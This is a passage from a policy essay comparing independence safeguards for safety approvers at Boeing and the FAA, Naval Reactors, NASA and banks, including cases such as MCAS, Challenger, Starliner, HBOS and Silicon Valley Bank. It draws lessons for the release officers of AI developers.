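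Another decision looks more like a concession to the company's interests. In 2013 Boeing staff feared that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, the FAA might demand more certification work and pilot training. A member of the unit approved a plan to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing later told the committee that staff had only agreed to keep the name MCAS. The record of their meeting shows that they kept the name for internal use, but it also includes the plan for outsiders.

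### The 2016 survey on undue pressure

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed the members of its unit, and more than 520 replied. Of those, 39% said they had faced what the survey called "undue pressure", and 80% of this group had faced it more than once. Some 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Respondents attributed the pressure to heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of serving as both the FAA's representatives and Boeing's experts. A whistleblower later gave the results to the committee.

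The committee describes the 39% in one place as the share who had experienced undue pressure and in another as the share who had perceived potential undue pressure, which is a weaker claim. If the unit had about 1,500 members at the time, only around a third replied. People who had felt pressure may have been more likely to reply, or less likely because they were afraid. No comparable survey exists of the representatives the FAA used to appoint, so the results don't show that pressure rose when Boeing began choosing them.

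Boeing's chief executive at the time, Dennis Muilenburg, pointed out that 97% of respondents understood the process for reporting undue pressure. This is compatible with the other results, since someone can know how to report pressure and still be afraid to do so. Muilenburg accepted that Boeing faced competitive pressure every day but said it never took priority over safety.

The FAA had some warning before the survey. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing paid $12m over various failures and agreed that the two most senior people in its unit would "not advocate" for the company. Claims Journal (2020) reports that the FAA also sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure on unit members in June 2019 and March 2020.

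### Why the FAA still delegates

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to approve aircraft designs itself, and it lacks Boeing's detailed knowledge of its aircraft. The agency has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers, according to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* on the travel blog View from the Wing. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. Regulators in other countries also delegate. If the FAA stopped delegating, it would have to hire many people from the same industry or approve designs more slowly and with less understanding of them.

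Supporters of delegation can also cite the safety record of American airlines, which had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018 while operating more than ten million flights a year. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reports that the FAA responded to the committee's findings by saying its processes "have consistently produced safe aircraft designs". But many of the aircraft in service during those years dated from before 2009, so the record supports delegation in general better than it supports the newer version.

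The shortage of expertise is a good reason to use company engineers but a weaker reason to let the company choose them, because the FAA had used company engineers for decades while choosing them itself. The better argument for letting Boeing choose is that vetting 1,500 people takes time, and Boeing's managers probably knew better than the FAA which engineers were competent. Governments that want to check frontier AI models are also short of experts, and they too could appoint a developer's employees without letting the developer choose them.

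### What Congress changed in 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 let the company keep choosing these employees but required FAA approval of its choices. It also set rules on their qualifications and banned interference with their work for the agency. Anthropic's trustees have a similar power to approve the company's choice of external reviewers. In both cases the outside body can reject a poor candidate but can't make the company nominate its most stubborn one.

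Before the crashes, FAA rules already required Boeing to keep interference and conflicting duties from affecting the unit's work, yet many of its members reported undue pressure in 2016. The new law put the ban into statute, but someone still had to detect interference and prove it.

Boeing also made its own changes. In 2021 it separated the unit's management from the company's design engineers and business divisions. A year later it appointed an ombudsperson, a neutral third party whom the unit's members could ask for advice about problems at work.

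### Fear of retaliation in 2024

Congress had also ordered an expert review. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, interviewed over 250 people at Boeing and the FAA, and reported in February 2024. It concluded that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate, particularly through pay and through the ranking that decides whom the company furloughs first.

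After raising concerns about interference, some members of the unit noticed their managers treating them differently or received new assignments they hadn't asked for. Others told the panel they did not get a raise they expected, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. Boeing replied that it strictly prohibits retaliation.

A missed raise is much harder to prove than a dismissal, because a manager can nearly always find another explanation. It can also deter people just as effectively. Suppose an officer who blocks a release has a 60% chance of missing raises worth $150,000 over her career. Her expected loss is $90,000, the same as from a 3% chance of losing a job worth $3m to her. An AI developer that protects its release officer only against dismissal would not reduce this loss.

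The panel found other weaknesses in the unit's independence:

- Some engineers still reported to their old supervisors, although the organisation chart had changed.
- Supervisors who controlled an engineer's pay and career took part in the annual audit of her work for the FAA.
- Boeing could not supply figures to show whether its reforms were working.
- Experienced members were leaving, and the company was not replacing them.
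- FAA managers had sometimes agreed with Boeing to overrule a unit member and the agency's own oversight team without consulting either.

The last of these is a reason to doubt that a regulator will back up an employee who says no. An officer who refuses her employer and then sees the regulator's managers side with the employer will probably be more reluctant to refuse next time.

The panel did not estimate how common retaliation was. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. Still, the people who reported retaliation had little to gain by inventing it.

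A statement at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on the report called the continuing interference unacceptable and urged the FAA to support the employees who raised safety problems. The panel had given Boeing six months to produce an action plan, but the FAA's administrator cut this to 90 days. The FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone, according to the agency's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

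### The door plug accident

In January 2024, a few weeks before the panel reported, an improperly installed door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The aircraft landed safely and nobody was seriously hurt, according to Flying's *DOT Audit*.

Boeing's unit could not have issued the final certificate for that aircraft. After the MAX crashes, the FAA had taken back the job of certifying that each finished MAX matched its approved design and was safe to fly. From November 2019, FAA inspectors signed every airworthiness certificate for the MAX, as View from the Wing explains. An FAA inspector had therefore presumably approved an aircraft with a badly fitted door plug. Being independent of Boeing does little to help an inspector who can't see a fault, and an inspector who examines a finished aircraft may not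 see how workers put it together.

The FAA also oversaw Boeing's production poorly. In October 2024 the Transportation Department's inspector general judged the FAA's efforts to deal with production problems and allegations of undue pressure "not effective", as AIN's *DOT IG* (2024) reports. The agency did not use data to decide where to audit. It limited MAX production after the accident and later sought $3.1m in fines for alleged safety violations, according to Fortune (2025), but that was a small sum for a company of Boeing's size.

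### How Boeing got its certificates back

The FAA renewed Boeing's overall delegation for three years in May 2025. On 29 September it began letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to spend more time watching production. On 17 July 2026 it announced that Boeing could issue all of these certificates again, after what the FAA (2026) described as eight months of consistent production quality. Walsh (2026) reports in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* that Boeing's staff and the FAA's inspectors produced comparable results over that period.

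Having Boeing's staff and FAA inspectors work alternate weeks was a sensible way to test the staff, because both groups judged similar aircraft at about the same time. An earlier attempt to restore the staff's powers, in August 2023, had a much weaker basis. View from the Wing reports that the inspector general found no objective criteria behind it, and that the case for the 787 rested on only three inspections. But Boeing's staff presumably knew in 2025 that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors, so they had good reason to be strict. They may become less careful now that the comparison is over.

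The restored power also covers only finished aircraft, and Boeing still cannot approve the design of the MAX 7 or MAX 10 on its own. Approving a new AI model is more like approving a new aircraft design than issuing an airworthiness certificate, which resembles a Qualified Person's release of a batch of medicine. The good results of 2025 and 2026 are therefore weak evidence that employees would refuse a flawed design, which they failed to do with MCAS.

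A developer could adapt the comparison by asking its release officer and an outside evaluator to judge the same model before either learns the other's view. Having them take turns judging releases would be too slow when there are only a few a year. If the officer was regularly more lenient, the board would have a reason to investigate.

### How much depended on who chose them

The evidence doesn't show how much Boeing's power to choose its own approvers contributed to the crashes, because other things changed too. When the FAA gave Boeing that power, it also put the approvers under Boeing's management and moved them further from the FAA's experts, and it later delegated far more of the MAX's certification. Any of these changes could have weakened the approvers' judgement. The committee investigated only Boeing's unit, so it couldn't compare that unit with manufacturers that chose their own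 approvers and had no such disaster. There are also no figures for how often approvers refused an approval under each system.

At least one person chosen under Boeing's system asked the right question about MCAS more than a year before certification. The case is therefore stronger evidence against letting an employer control its approvers' pay and contact with the regulator than against letting it choose them. It is impossible to tell whether open competition would have produced better approvers, because there is no sign that either Boeing or the FAA used it.

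If an AI developer's chief executive picks the release officer, the board could still set the officer's pay. The developer could also require the officer to send any serious technical question, and the answer she received, to someone outside the project. Under such a rule at Boeing, an FAA engineer might have read the claim that MCAS would shut itself down and asked the company to prove it.

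## Naval Reactors and NASA's technical authority

Naval Reactors, the US office in charge of the navy's nuclear propulsion, sets the limits within which captains may run their reactors. Its director normally serves eight years. NASA, the US space agency, lost two space shuttles and 14 astronauts before it gave engineers outside its programmes a formal power to withhold consent. The board that investigated the second loss recommended this power, with Naval Reactors as one of its models. NASA adopted the separate funding but not the long term of office, so comparing the two bodies gives some idea of how much each protection matters.

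### A term set by law

The director's post rests on an executive order that President Reagan issued in February 1982. The U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), which Congress enacted in December 2025, gives the order the force of statute, and only a new law can change it. A president therefore can't abolish the post with another order, whereas OpenAI's leaders could apparently let the post of Head of Preparedness lapse in a reorganisation.

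The director of Naval Reactors may be a civilian or a naval officer but must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion. The Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy appoint the director with the president's approval. Nothing requires them to advertise the post or compare candidates, so they have discretion to choose among people who meet the legal qualifications, as with the appointment of a Qualified Person in medicines.

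The two secretaries can end the term early without giving a reason, but both must agree. In the illustration from the first section, an officer with a 30% chance of losing her job for a refusal stopped a release only if she thought harm more than 90% likely. If two bosses had to agree to dismiss her, and each independently had a 30% chance of doing so, her risk would fall to 9% and her threshold to 27%. The real protection is probably weaker, because both secretaries serve the same president.

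With a long term, a director who approves a bad design also has a good chance of still being in charge when it fails. OpenAI's heads of Preparedness, by contrast, changed so often that each could expect to have moved on before a mistake was discovered.

The order provides for an officer who becomes director to be nominated for admiral, which leaves little further promotion to hope for. But Admiral John Richardson left in 2015, after about three years as director, to become Chief of Naval Operations, to whom the director reports. A fixed term protects the holder from dismissal, but she may still want a better job.

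### What the director controls

The director is responsible for reactors from research and design through construction, testing and operation to disposal. The director sets and enforces the safety standards, supervises two laboratories and runs the training. Nobody can choose or assign the people who operate the reactors without the director's agreement. The director also has direct access to both secretaries, and can therefore bypass the admirals and officials in between.

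Fleet commanders decide where the ships go and what they do there. They want ships at sea, but the director of Naval Reactors can insist on limits that keep some from sailing as planned. Within the reactor programme, however, the director both designs reactors and judges them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a similar conflict.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) nevertheless described the combination as a strength. At Naval Reactors, the engineers who own the technical requirements are also responsible for safety, so a separate safety office does not have to press them about it. The board also praised the navy for keeping technical and funding authority away from managers who worry about cost and schedule. That separation holds for the managers who build and sail ships, but less so for the director, whose duties under the order include procurement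 and finance.

### Rickover's interviews

Admiral Hyman Rickover built the programme from the late 1940s and ran it until January 1982. His engineers first questioned each officer who applied to join, mostly on technical subjects. Rickover then interviewed the candidate himself and made the decision.

Jimmy Carter, the future president, applied as a young officer and described his interview in his memoir *Why Not the Best?* It lasted more than two hours. Rickover let him choose the subjects, then asked harder and harder questions until Carter ran out of answers. Carter said proudly that he had come 59th in a class of 820 at the Naval Academy. Rickover asked whether he had done his best. When Carter admitted that he hadn't always, Rickover asked, "Why not?", but he still accepted him. Other candidates remembered sitting in a chair with shortened front legs, which made them slide forward, or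 being sent to a closet to think about a bad answer.

Rickover chose officers at his own discretion, but he understood the job extremely well and had every reason to want competent people. An AI company's chief executive may know much less about testing models, and may not want a release officer to be too good at finding problems. Rickover's mistakes could also be caught later, because the officers he accepted then spent about a year in classrooms and at training reactors, where they could still fail.

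It is hard to tell how well Rickover's interviews worked, because the candidates he rejected never ran a naval reactor and couldn't be compared with those he accepted. Research on hiring has found that unstructured interviews predict job performance poorly, though his technical questions were closer to a job knowledge test, which predicts it better. Seating candidates in a short-legged chair may have tested little more than their patience.

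The objections to Rickover's power are serious. Rejected candidates had no published criteria to cite and no real way to appeal. A navy board later found that General Dynamics, which built submarines for the programme, had given Rickover gifts worth about $67,000 over 16 years. Navy Secretary John Lehman censured him in 1985. Rickover said the gifts had never affected his decisions, but an official who judges a company's work shouldn't accept gifts from it.

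Rickover was also very hard to replace. He stayed until he was 82, with the help of allies in Congress, and for his last two decades he needed a new extension about every two years. The 1982 order took effect as he left. Its stated purpose was to preserve the practices he had developed, but its eight-year term also made it less likely that one person would hold the post for a generation. His successors have continued the personal interviews.

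### How good the safety record is

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that American naval reactors had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years by 2003 without a reactor accident. The navy lost two nuclear-powered submarines in the 1960s, the Thresher and the Scorpion, but the board didn't count either loss as a reactor accident.

The excellent record is weaker evidence on its own than it looks. Civil power reactors worldwide had run for roughly 11,000 reactor-years by then, with two famous accidents, at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. A fleet with the same accident rate would have about a 37% chance of running for 5,500 reactor-years without one. The Soviet navy, perhaps a better comparison, had several fatal reactor accidents, so naval reactors are not inherently safe. But the two navies differed in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of the director's post.

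The record also continued for two decades after Rickover left, which suggests that the programme didn't depend on him alone.

### The night before the Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986 NASA was preparing to launch the space shuttle Challenger in unusually cold weather. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, feared that the cold would stop the rubber O-rings in the joints from sealing properly. They advised NASA in writing not to launch below 53°F (12°C). NASA found this unacceptable and asked them to reassess the data.

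Thiokol's staff in Utah left the conference call to confer and returned 30 minutes later to approve the launch. The Salt Lake Tribune (2021) reports that company executives, who didn't want to upset NASA, had pressed the engineers to comply. NASA had planned a record 15 shuttle flights that year. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so his supervisor signed it. Challenger broke apart the next morning, 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

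McDonald's refusal achieved nothing that night because NASA needed a signature from Thiokol and could accept one from someone else at the company. A developer that gives an officer approval authority should therefore specify who, if anyone, can sign in her place, and bar her managers from signing after she has refused.

Her refusal should also go to whoever makes the final decision. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who decided to launch did not know that Thiokol had originally advised against it or that its engineers still objected. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. A rule requiring McDonald's objection to be sent with the signed approval might have saved the crew, even if he had no veto.

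The burden of proof mattered too, because whoever sets it largely makes the decision when the evidence is as uncertain as it was here. McDonald later testified that the data were "not totally conclusive", although some pointed in the wrong direction. Normally the engineers had to prove that a launch was safe. This time, he recalled, NASA seemed to want them to prove that it would fail, which they couldn't do.

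McDonald told the commission what had happened, and Thiokol demoted him. GPB reports that members of the commission and Congress intervened on his behalf, which is more help than most engineers could count on. He got his job back and later redesigned parts of the shuttle, according to Chapman University's *Engineer who tried to stop Challenger launch donates papers to Chapman* (2016).

### Safety offices that depended on the programmes

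The commission wanted NASA to set up a safety office with direct authority and enough staff of its own, independent of the programmes. NASA created an office in July 1986 but didn't give its head direct authority, and safety work still depended on the programmes for money. In 1990 government auditors found that the safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee, and NASA did not change this. In 2002 a task force suggested giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" to each launch, so that it could stop any launch.

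A piece of insulating foam hit the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during its launch in January 2003. Engineers assessing the damage asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, but the programme's managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the crew was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. Safety staff attended the relevant meetings but were largely silent. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven people aboard.

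The investigation board concluded that NASA had reversed the burden of proof, as it had with Challenger. It also found that more than 3,200 parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle and its crew were flying under waivers, or formal exceptions to the technical rules. More than a third of these waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported at the time.

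The board recommended an independent technical authority that would:

- set the technical standards and be the only body able to waive them
- decide what counts as an anomaly
- verify independently that a shuttle was ready for launch
- get its money directly from headquarters and have no responsibility for schedule or cost

The second power matters because shuttle managers had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem, so they no longer asked the questions they would have asked about a safety problem. An AI developer's release officer would need a similar power to decide whether a strange test result was an incident.

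The board praised Naval Reactors' long term of office as a way of retaining knowledge, but it did not recommend a fixed term for NASA's technical authority. It also called eight years a minimum, which the order doesn't support.

### What NASA built

NASA first gave technical authority to named specialists called technical warrant holders, who answered to the agency's chief engineer. In 2006 it moved to a simpler arrangement that works mostly through its field centres, such as the Johnson Space Center. Separate technical authorities now cover engineering, safety, and crew health. They work alongside a programme, but their funding and formal authority come from outside it.

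If a technical authority and a programme manager disagree, the dispute goes up both chains of command under NASA's rules, one level at a time, as far as the agency's administrator if necessary. Other staff can also file a formal dissent, which someone more senior has to resolve, unlike the recorded dissent in OpenAI's guidelines. Anthropic's policy has no equivalent rule for a disagreement between its chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

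The technical authorities' veto is limited, because a programme manager may go ahead at his own risk while a dispute continues, provided he informs the next level up. The rules are stricter when people could be harmed. The technical authorities must then agree that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the people who will bear it must consent. The public can't consent to an AI release in this way, which makes an independent officer's agreement more important.

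Moving the authority to the centres had a drawback. A centre's engineers know the work well and have careers outside any one programme, but the centre relies on programmes for much of its work, and its director may not want to offend the people who run them.

### Whether to bring a crew home on Starliner

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station on its first crewed flight. Five of its thrusters failed on the approach, and controllers recovered four in time to dock. NASA then had to decide whether the astronauts should come home in Starliner or wait months for seats on a SpaceX capsule.

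Boeing was confident that Starliner was safe, but NASA's engineers weren't sure. Ground tests showed that a thruster seal could swell with heat and restrict the flow of propellant. On 24 August NASA decided to bring the capsule back without its crew. NASA's representatives at the final review were unanimous, according to SpaceNews.

At the time, this looked like a success for the reforms. Kent Rominger, a member of NASA's outside safety panel, thought the culture appeared "healthy" and that people were speaking up. NASA's safety chief, Russ DeLoach, said the debate was going as it should.

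NASA's own review, finished in November 2025 and published the following February, was much less flattering. The investigators interviewed 66 people. Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, quotes their finding that the technical authorities, among others, felt the programme undervalued or ignored their views. It took "governance intervention" to ensure that staff did more analysis before the final decision. Many people thought the leaders of NASA's commercial crew programme had decided early in favour of using Starliner, and one interviewee recalled colleagues asking, "Why bother?"

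The Space Review's *We failed them* adds that some staff felt they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. McDonald had made the same complaint 38 years earlier. Roulette quotes another interviewee who saw no clear path for resolving conflict between the teams, even though NASA had a written one.

Part of the explanation may be that the formal procedure starts late. According to The Space Review, DeLoach said that in mid-August there was no decision yet to dissent from, and that most people just wanted more work done. By then the programme's leaders had been signalling their preference for weeks, and a right to dissent from the eventual decision does little for people who have already concluded that objecting is pointless.

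Rominger and DeLoach were not necessarily careless, since they could see people arguing, but it took dozens of interviews to find out how those people felt about it. An auditor who wants to know whether a developer's safety staff can speak freely should probably interview them in private rather than rely on watching a meeting.

The system did lead to a cautious decision, but it is harder to say whether that decision was right. The empty capsule landed safely, though one of its own thrusters failed during the descent. According to the review, a crew on board would have died if the one remaining backup had failed too. NASA was also lucky to have a second spacecraft to bring the astronauts home, which the shuttle crew with a damaged wing in 2003 did not have. Even so, refusing Starliner caused a long delay and a lot of embarrassment.

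The technical authorities apparently did more to contain the problem than to prevent it. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed flights, and NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight that followed without resolving the underlying heat problem. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, blamed this partly on the agency's hands-off management of the contract, which left NASA knowing too little about the spacecraft to certify it with confidence (SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026)). Isaacman was criticising his predecessors and had twice flown with SpaceX, Boeing's competitor, but the investigators had finished their report before he took office. NASA also conceded that wanting two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions.

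### What term, money and career each add

| | Naval Reactors | NASA before Columbia | NASA since the reforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Eight years, unless two secretaries agree to change it | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| Money | The director manages the programme's own funds | Safety staff relied largely on the programmes they checked | Comes from outside the programme |
| Career | Director must have experience in the field, and key staff rotate between headquarters and field posts | Safety work had lost prestige and experienced people | Holders belong to a line of authority outside the programme |

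A fixed term mainly protects the holder from dismissal and gives her time to learn. A separate budget lets her get evidence that the programme would prefer not to pay for, so she can estimate the risk more accurately. Her career path determines how well she understands the work and who can reward or punish her after the decision. Thiokol demoted McDonald, for example, and protection against dismissal would not have prevented that.

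The evidence can't properly separate the effects of the three. Naval Reactors has all of them, but it also controls design and training and works with a technology that changes fairly slowly. The closest test of independent funding is to compare NASA before and after the reforms. In 2003 its engineers couldn't get a photograph, while in 2024 they got weeks of thruster tests. But the memory of Columbia and having another capsule available probably helped too. The review also shows that independent funding did not make programme leaders listen.

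Naval Reactors' record supports fixed terms less strongly than its reputation suggests. The programme had no reactor accidents under Rickover, who depended on repeated short extensions, or in the next two decades under directors with eight-year terms. Rickover could be stubborn because Congress supported him. A release officer at an AI company has no such backing, so she probably needs a fixed term more than he did.

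## Bank chief risk officers and European data protection officers

A bank's chief risk officer oversees the risks that its lenders and traders take. A data protection officer advises an organisation on privacy law and checks whether it complies. Both usually work for the organisation they judge, as a release officer at an AI developer would, and regulators have written rules to keep them independent. A chief risk officer can strongly influence a bank's business, but the board can usually dismiss her. European law protects data protection officers much better, but they only give advice.

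### What the Basel guidance asks of banks

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors from many countries, publishes guidance on how banks should run themselves. It strengthened its advice on managing risk in *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015), and the current version is *Corporate governance* (2026). Every large or internationally active bank should have a chief risk officer with:

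- a direct line to the board or its risk committee, including the ability to meet them without the bank's executives
- access to all the information she needs
- no responsibility for any business that earns revenue, and no second senior job such as chief financial officer
- pay, a budget and performance reviews that the board or its risk committee approves

The committee calls holding two senior jobs at once "dual hatting" and accepts it only where a bank can't avoid it, for example because the bank is small. The EU's AI code has a similar condition for its monitoring executive. Anthropic would not meet the banking standard, because it has given its safety post to co-founders with other senior jobs.

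The board or its risk committee should also approve the chief risk officer's appointment and dismissal. If a bank removes her, it should announce this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. A chief executive who wants to remove her therefore has to persuade the directors and expect questions afterwards. But the guidance sets no term of office and doesn't limit the grounds for dismissal, so she has little protection if the board agrees with the chief executive.

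The Basel Committee is vaguer about how to choose a chief risk officer. It says banks should select senior managers through "an appropriate promotion or recruitment process" that considers the qualifications for the job. A bank could meet this standard by holding an open competition or by picking a favourite with the right experience.

A bank's chief risk officer turns the board's appetite for risk into limits for each part of the bank, challenges risky decisions and helps decide on new products. She has no general right to stop a deal. Some banks put her on the committee that approves loans, which can make it awkward for her to criticise a loan later. Other banks have therefore found it better to let her veto loans without having to approve them.

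A release officer could have the same problem. If she signs off a model in March and sees signs of danger in June, reporting them means admitting that she may have been wrong. A veto without a duty to approve would avoid this, but then a release would go ahead by default if she was slow or absent.

Each country decides how to apply the Basel guidance. Bahrain's central bank made the advice on removal a binding rule in *HC-6.6.13* (2018). Luxembourg requires the board to approve a chief risk officer's dismissal in advance, and Delano reported that the country's regulator fined the bank RBC Investor Services €120,000 for dismissing its officer without that approval. The fine was small for a bank and came after the dismissal, so it probably protected future officers more than the one dismissed.

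### Approval by a regulator before appointment

British banks can't put a chief risk officer or other top manager in post until a regulator has approved them. This rule is part of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which the government introduced in 2016 in response to the financial crisis. The bank assesses whether its candidate is "fit and proper", which covers honesty and competence, and then applies to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) or the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Once in post, senior managers are personally accountable for their part of the business.

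The bank chooses its candidate, and the regulator can reject her if she falls below a minimum standard. The regulator doesn't compare her with anyone else or require the bank to advertise the job.

It may also narrow the field of candidates. When the PRA proposed to clarify that it considers a candidate's earlier senior posts, one respondent warned of a "closed shop" in which banks would hire only people who had already held such posts. The PRA disagreed in its *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026), saying that there is no single right background. The risk would be greater in AI, where a regulator that favoured people with experience of safety posts at large developers would have very few to choose from.

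Approval need not take long. The PRA's median decision time fell from 62 days in the winter of 2024–25 to 28 days a year later. OpenAI took five and a half weeks to find a Head of Preparedness, so another four weeks for approval would have been tolerable if someone competent had filled in meanwhile.

British banks can use a stand-in when a vacancy is temporary or reasonably unforeseen. Until April 2026 they had 12 weeks to get a replacement approved, but now they only have to submit the application within that time. Some firms asked for about six months, but the PRA refused because a longer period might become the norm and weaken planning for departures. In October, however, the two regulators proposed 18 weeks.

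That proposal is part of a larger plan to cut the cost of the regime. The government consulted on changes to the law in July 2025 and introduced a bill in May 2026. For some senior posts, the bill would let regulators accept a notification from the bank instead of approving the candidate. A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026) lists the posts that the FCA would move to notification, including the chair of the board's risk committee and the head of internal audit. The regulators' consultation closes on 22 January 2027, and they aim to publish final rules by the end of June, according to Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026).

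It is not settled whether chief risk officers will still need approval. Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) does not list them among the posts that would need only notification. But they are also missing from Legal 500's summary of the posts for which the PRA would keep approval, which are chief executives, finance chiefs and chairs. Even if a chief risk officer still needs approval, the director who chairs the committee she reports to may not.

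HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that most respondents to the government's consultation supported more use of notification, partly because it would speed up hiring. A minority feared losing the regulator's objectivity and thought pressure inside a firm could lead to unsuitable appointments. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* had a similar worry. This objection is strongest for posts whose holders must resist the people who appoint them. A bank has its own good reasons to choose a capable finance chief, but it may be less willing to appoint an auditor who will stand up to it.

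### Paul Moore's dismissal from HBOS

A regulator's approval does little to protect an officer who later falls out with the chief executive. Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank, from 2002 to 2005. He had a duty to oversee its executives, much as a chief risk officer does, though he did not hold that post. In *Paul Moore's memo in full*, Moore (2009) wrote that he reported to the chief financial officer and that the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the regulator at the time, had approved him for two control functions.

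Moore alleges that HBOS pushed him out after he warned that it was "going too fast" in its sales and lending. Fraser reports Moore's claim that James Crosby, the chief executive, fired him in November 2004 after Moore presented research to the bank's audit committee.

According to The Herald, Crosby told a parliamentary commission that the bank had not removed Moore for being "a source of challenge". The accountancy firm KPMG had investigated in 2005 and supported the bank. It did not attribute Moore's removal to his being "excessively robust in the discharge of his functions", a phrase quoted in Compliance Monitor's *Right man for the job*. Crosby called the report completely independent, but KPMG was also the bank's auditor, and Moore told the Sunday Herald that it should not have been examining his allegations. The Herald names HBOS as the body that commissioned the report, while *FSA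 deputy chairman resigns over HBOS risk whistleblower* names the FSA.

HBOS came close to collapse in the financial crisis and had to merge with a competitor. This supports Moore's warnings but doesn't establish why he lost his job. There is better evidence that his department was weak, because the FSA found in December 2004 that the bank's group risk staff still lacked the necessary influence over the business.

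Moore also disputes that the bank could have made his job redundant, since the regulator required someone to do it. A rule requiring the post would stop a company from abolishing it, as OpenAI seems to have done with its Head of Preparedness, but not from replacing the person in it. Today's Basel guidance on dismissals would not have protected Moore either, because it covers only chief risk officers and people in equivalent, equally independent posts, and he reported to the chief financial officer. The FSA might not have helped him much, since Crosby later became its deputy chairman. Crosby resigned in February 2009 after Moore gave evidence to Parliament.

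### Silicon Valley Bank without a risk officer

Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender to technology companies, failed in March 2023. Its chief risk officer, Laura Izurieta, had stepped down on 29 April 2022 and moved to a temporary role that included helping to find her successor. Kim Olson, a former bank supervisor, replaced her in December. The bank therefore had no permanent chief risk officer for more than seven months, while rising interest rates reduced the value of its investments.

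The bank was slow to fill the vacancy, even though the post was fairly independent on paper. The board's risk committee hired the officer, evaluated her and could dismiss her, according to Fortune (2023). Olson was to report to both the committee's chair and the chief executive.

Outsiders also had trouble learning why Izurieta had left. American Banker's *SVB Financial names its next chief risk officer* described her as having retired. A week before it failed, the bank disclosed that it had started the talks about her leaving, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023). The bank may have had a good reason, such as wanting a better risk officer. But a rule that makes companies announce removals won't achieve much if companies can call them retirements.

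The vacancy was probably not the main cause of the bank's failure. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed executives who failed to manage basic risks, directors who failed to hold them to account, and its own supervisors, who did not act forcefully enough. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that the bank had put much of its money into long-term securities while rates were low, then removed the hedges that would have limited its losses when rates rose. Izurieta was presumably still in the job when the bank bought many of those securities.

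An AI developer could guard against a long vacancy by promising to release no new frontier model if the post stays empty for more than 12 weeks. The chief executive would then have a commercial reason to find a successor, but would also be somewhat tempted to accept the first available candidate.

### Three studies of risk officers

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, on how strong and independent their risk staff were. From 1995 to 2010, companies that scored higher in one year had lower tail risk (the risk of rare but very large losses) in the next. They also earned higher returns on their assets. Those with high scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it.

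In an earlier draft covering the 74 largest listed companies, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) also found that those with high scores in 2006 held fewer of the mortgage-backed securities at the centre of the crisis and traded less in derivatives. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, and they can reduce a bank's risk or add to it.

The officer's reporting line seems to matter as well. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied up to 372 American banks in 2007 and 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board rather than the chief executive had significantly better share returns and return on equity, which mostly meant smaller losses. They found that the usual measures of good governance, such as board independence, made no significant difference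 or even went with worse results.

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) found in *The Hazards of Expert Control* that banks which appointed chief risk officers went on to use more of the new, complex derivatives. They studied the 157 largest American banks, according to Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017). They suggest two reasons for the increase. First, many of the officers wanted to earn as much as possible for a given amount of risk, and derivatives helped them do so. Pernell, quoted by the American Sociological Association, said they saw derivatives as a way to bring risk "up to the edge of allowable limits". Second, other managers may have become less careful because the bank now had someone whose job was to worry about risk.

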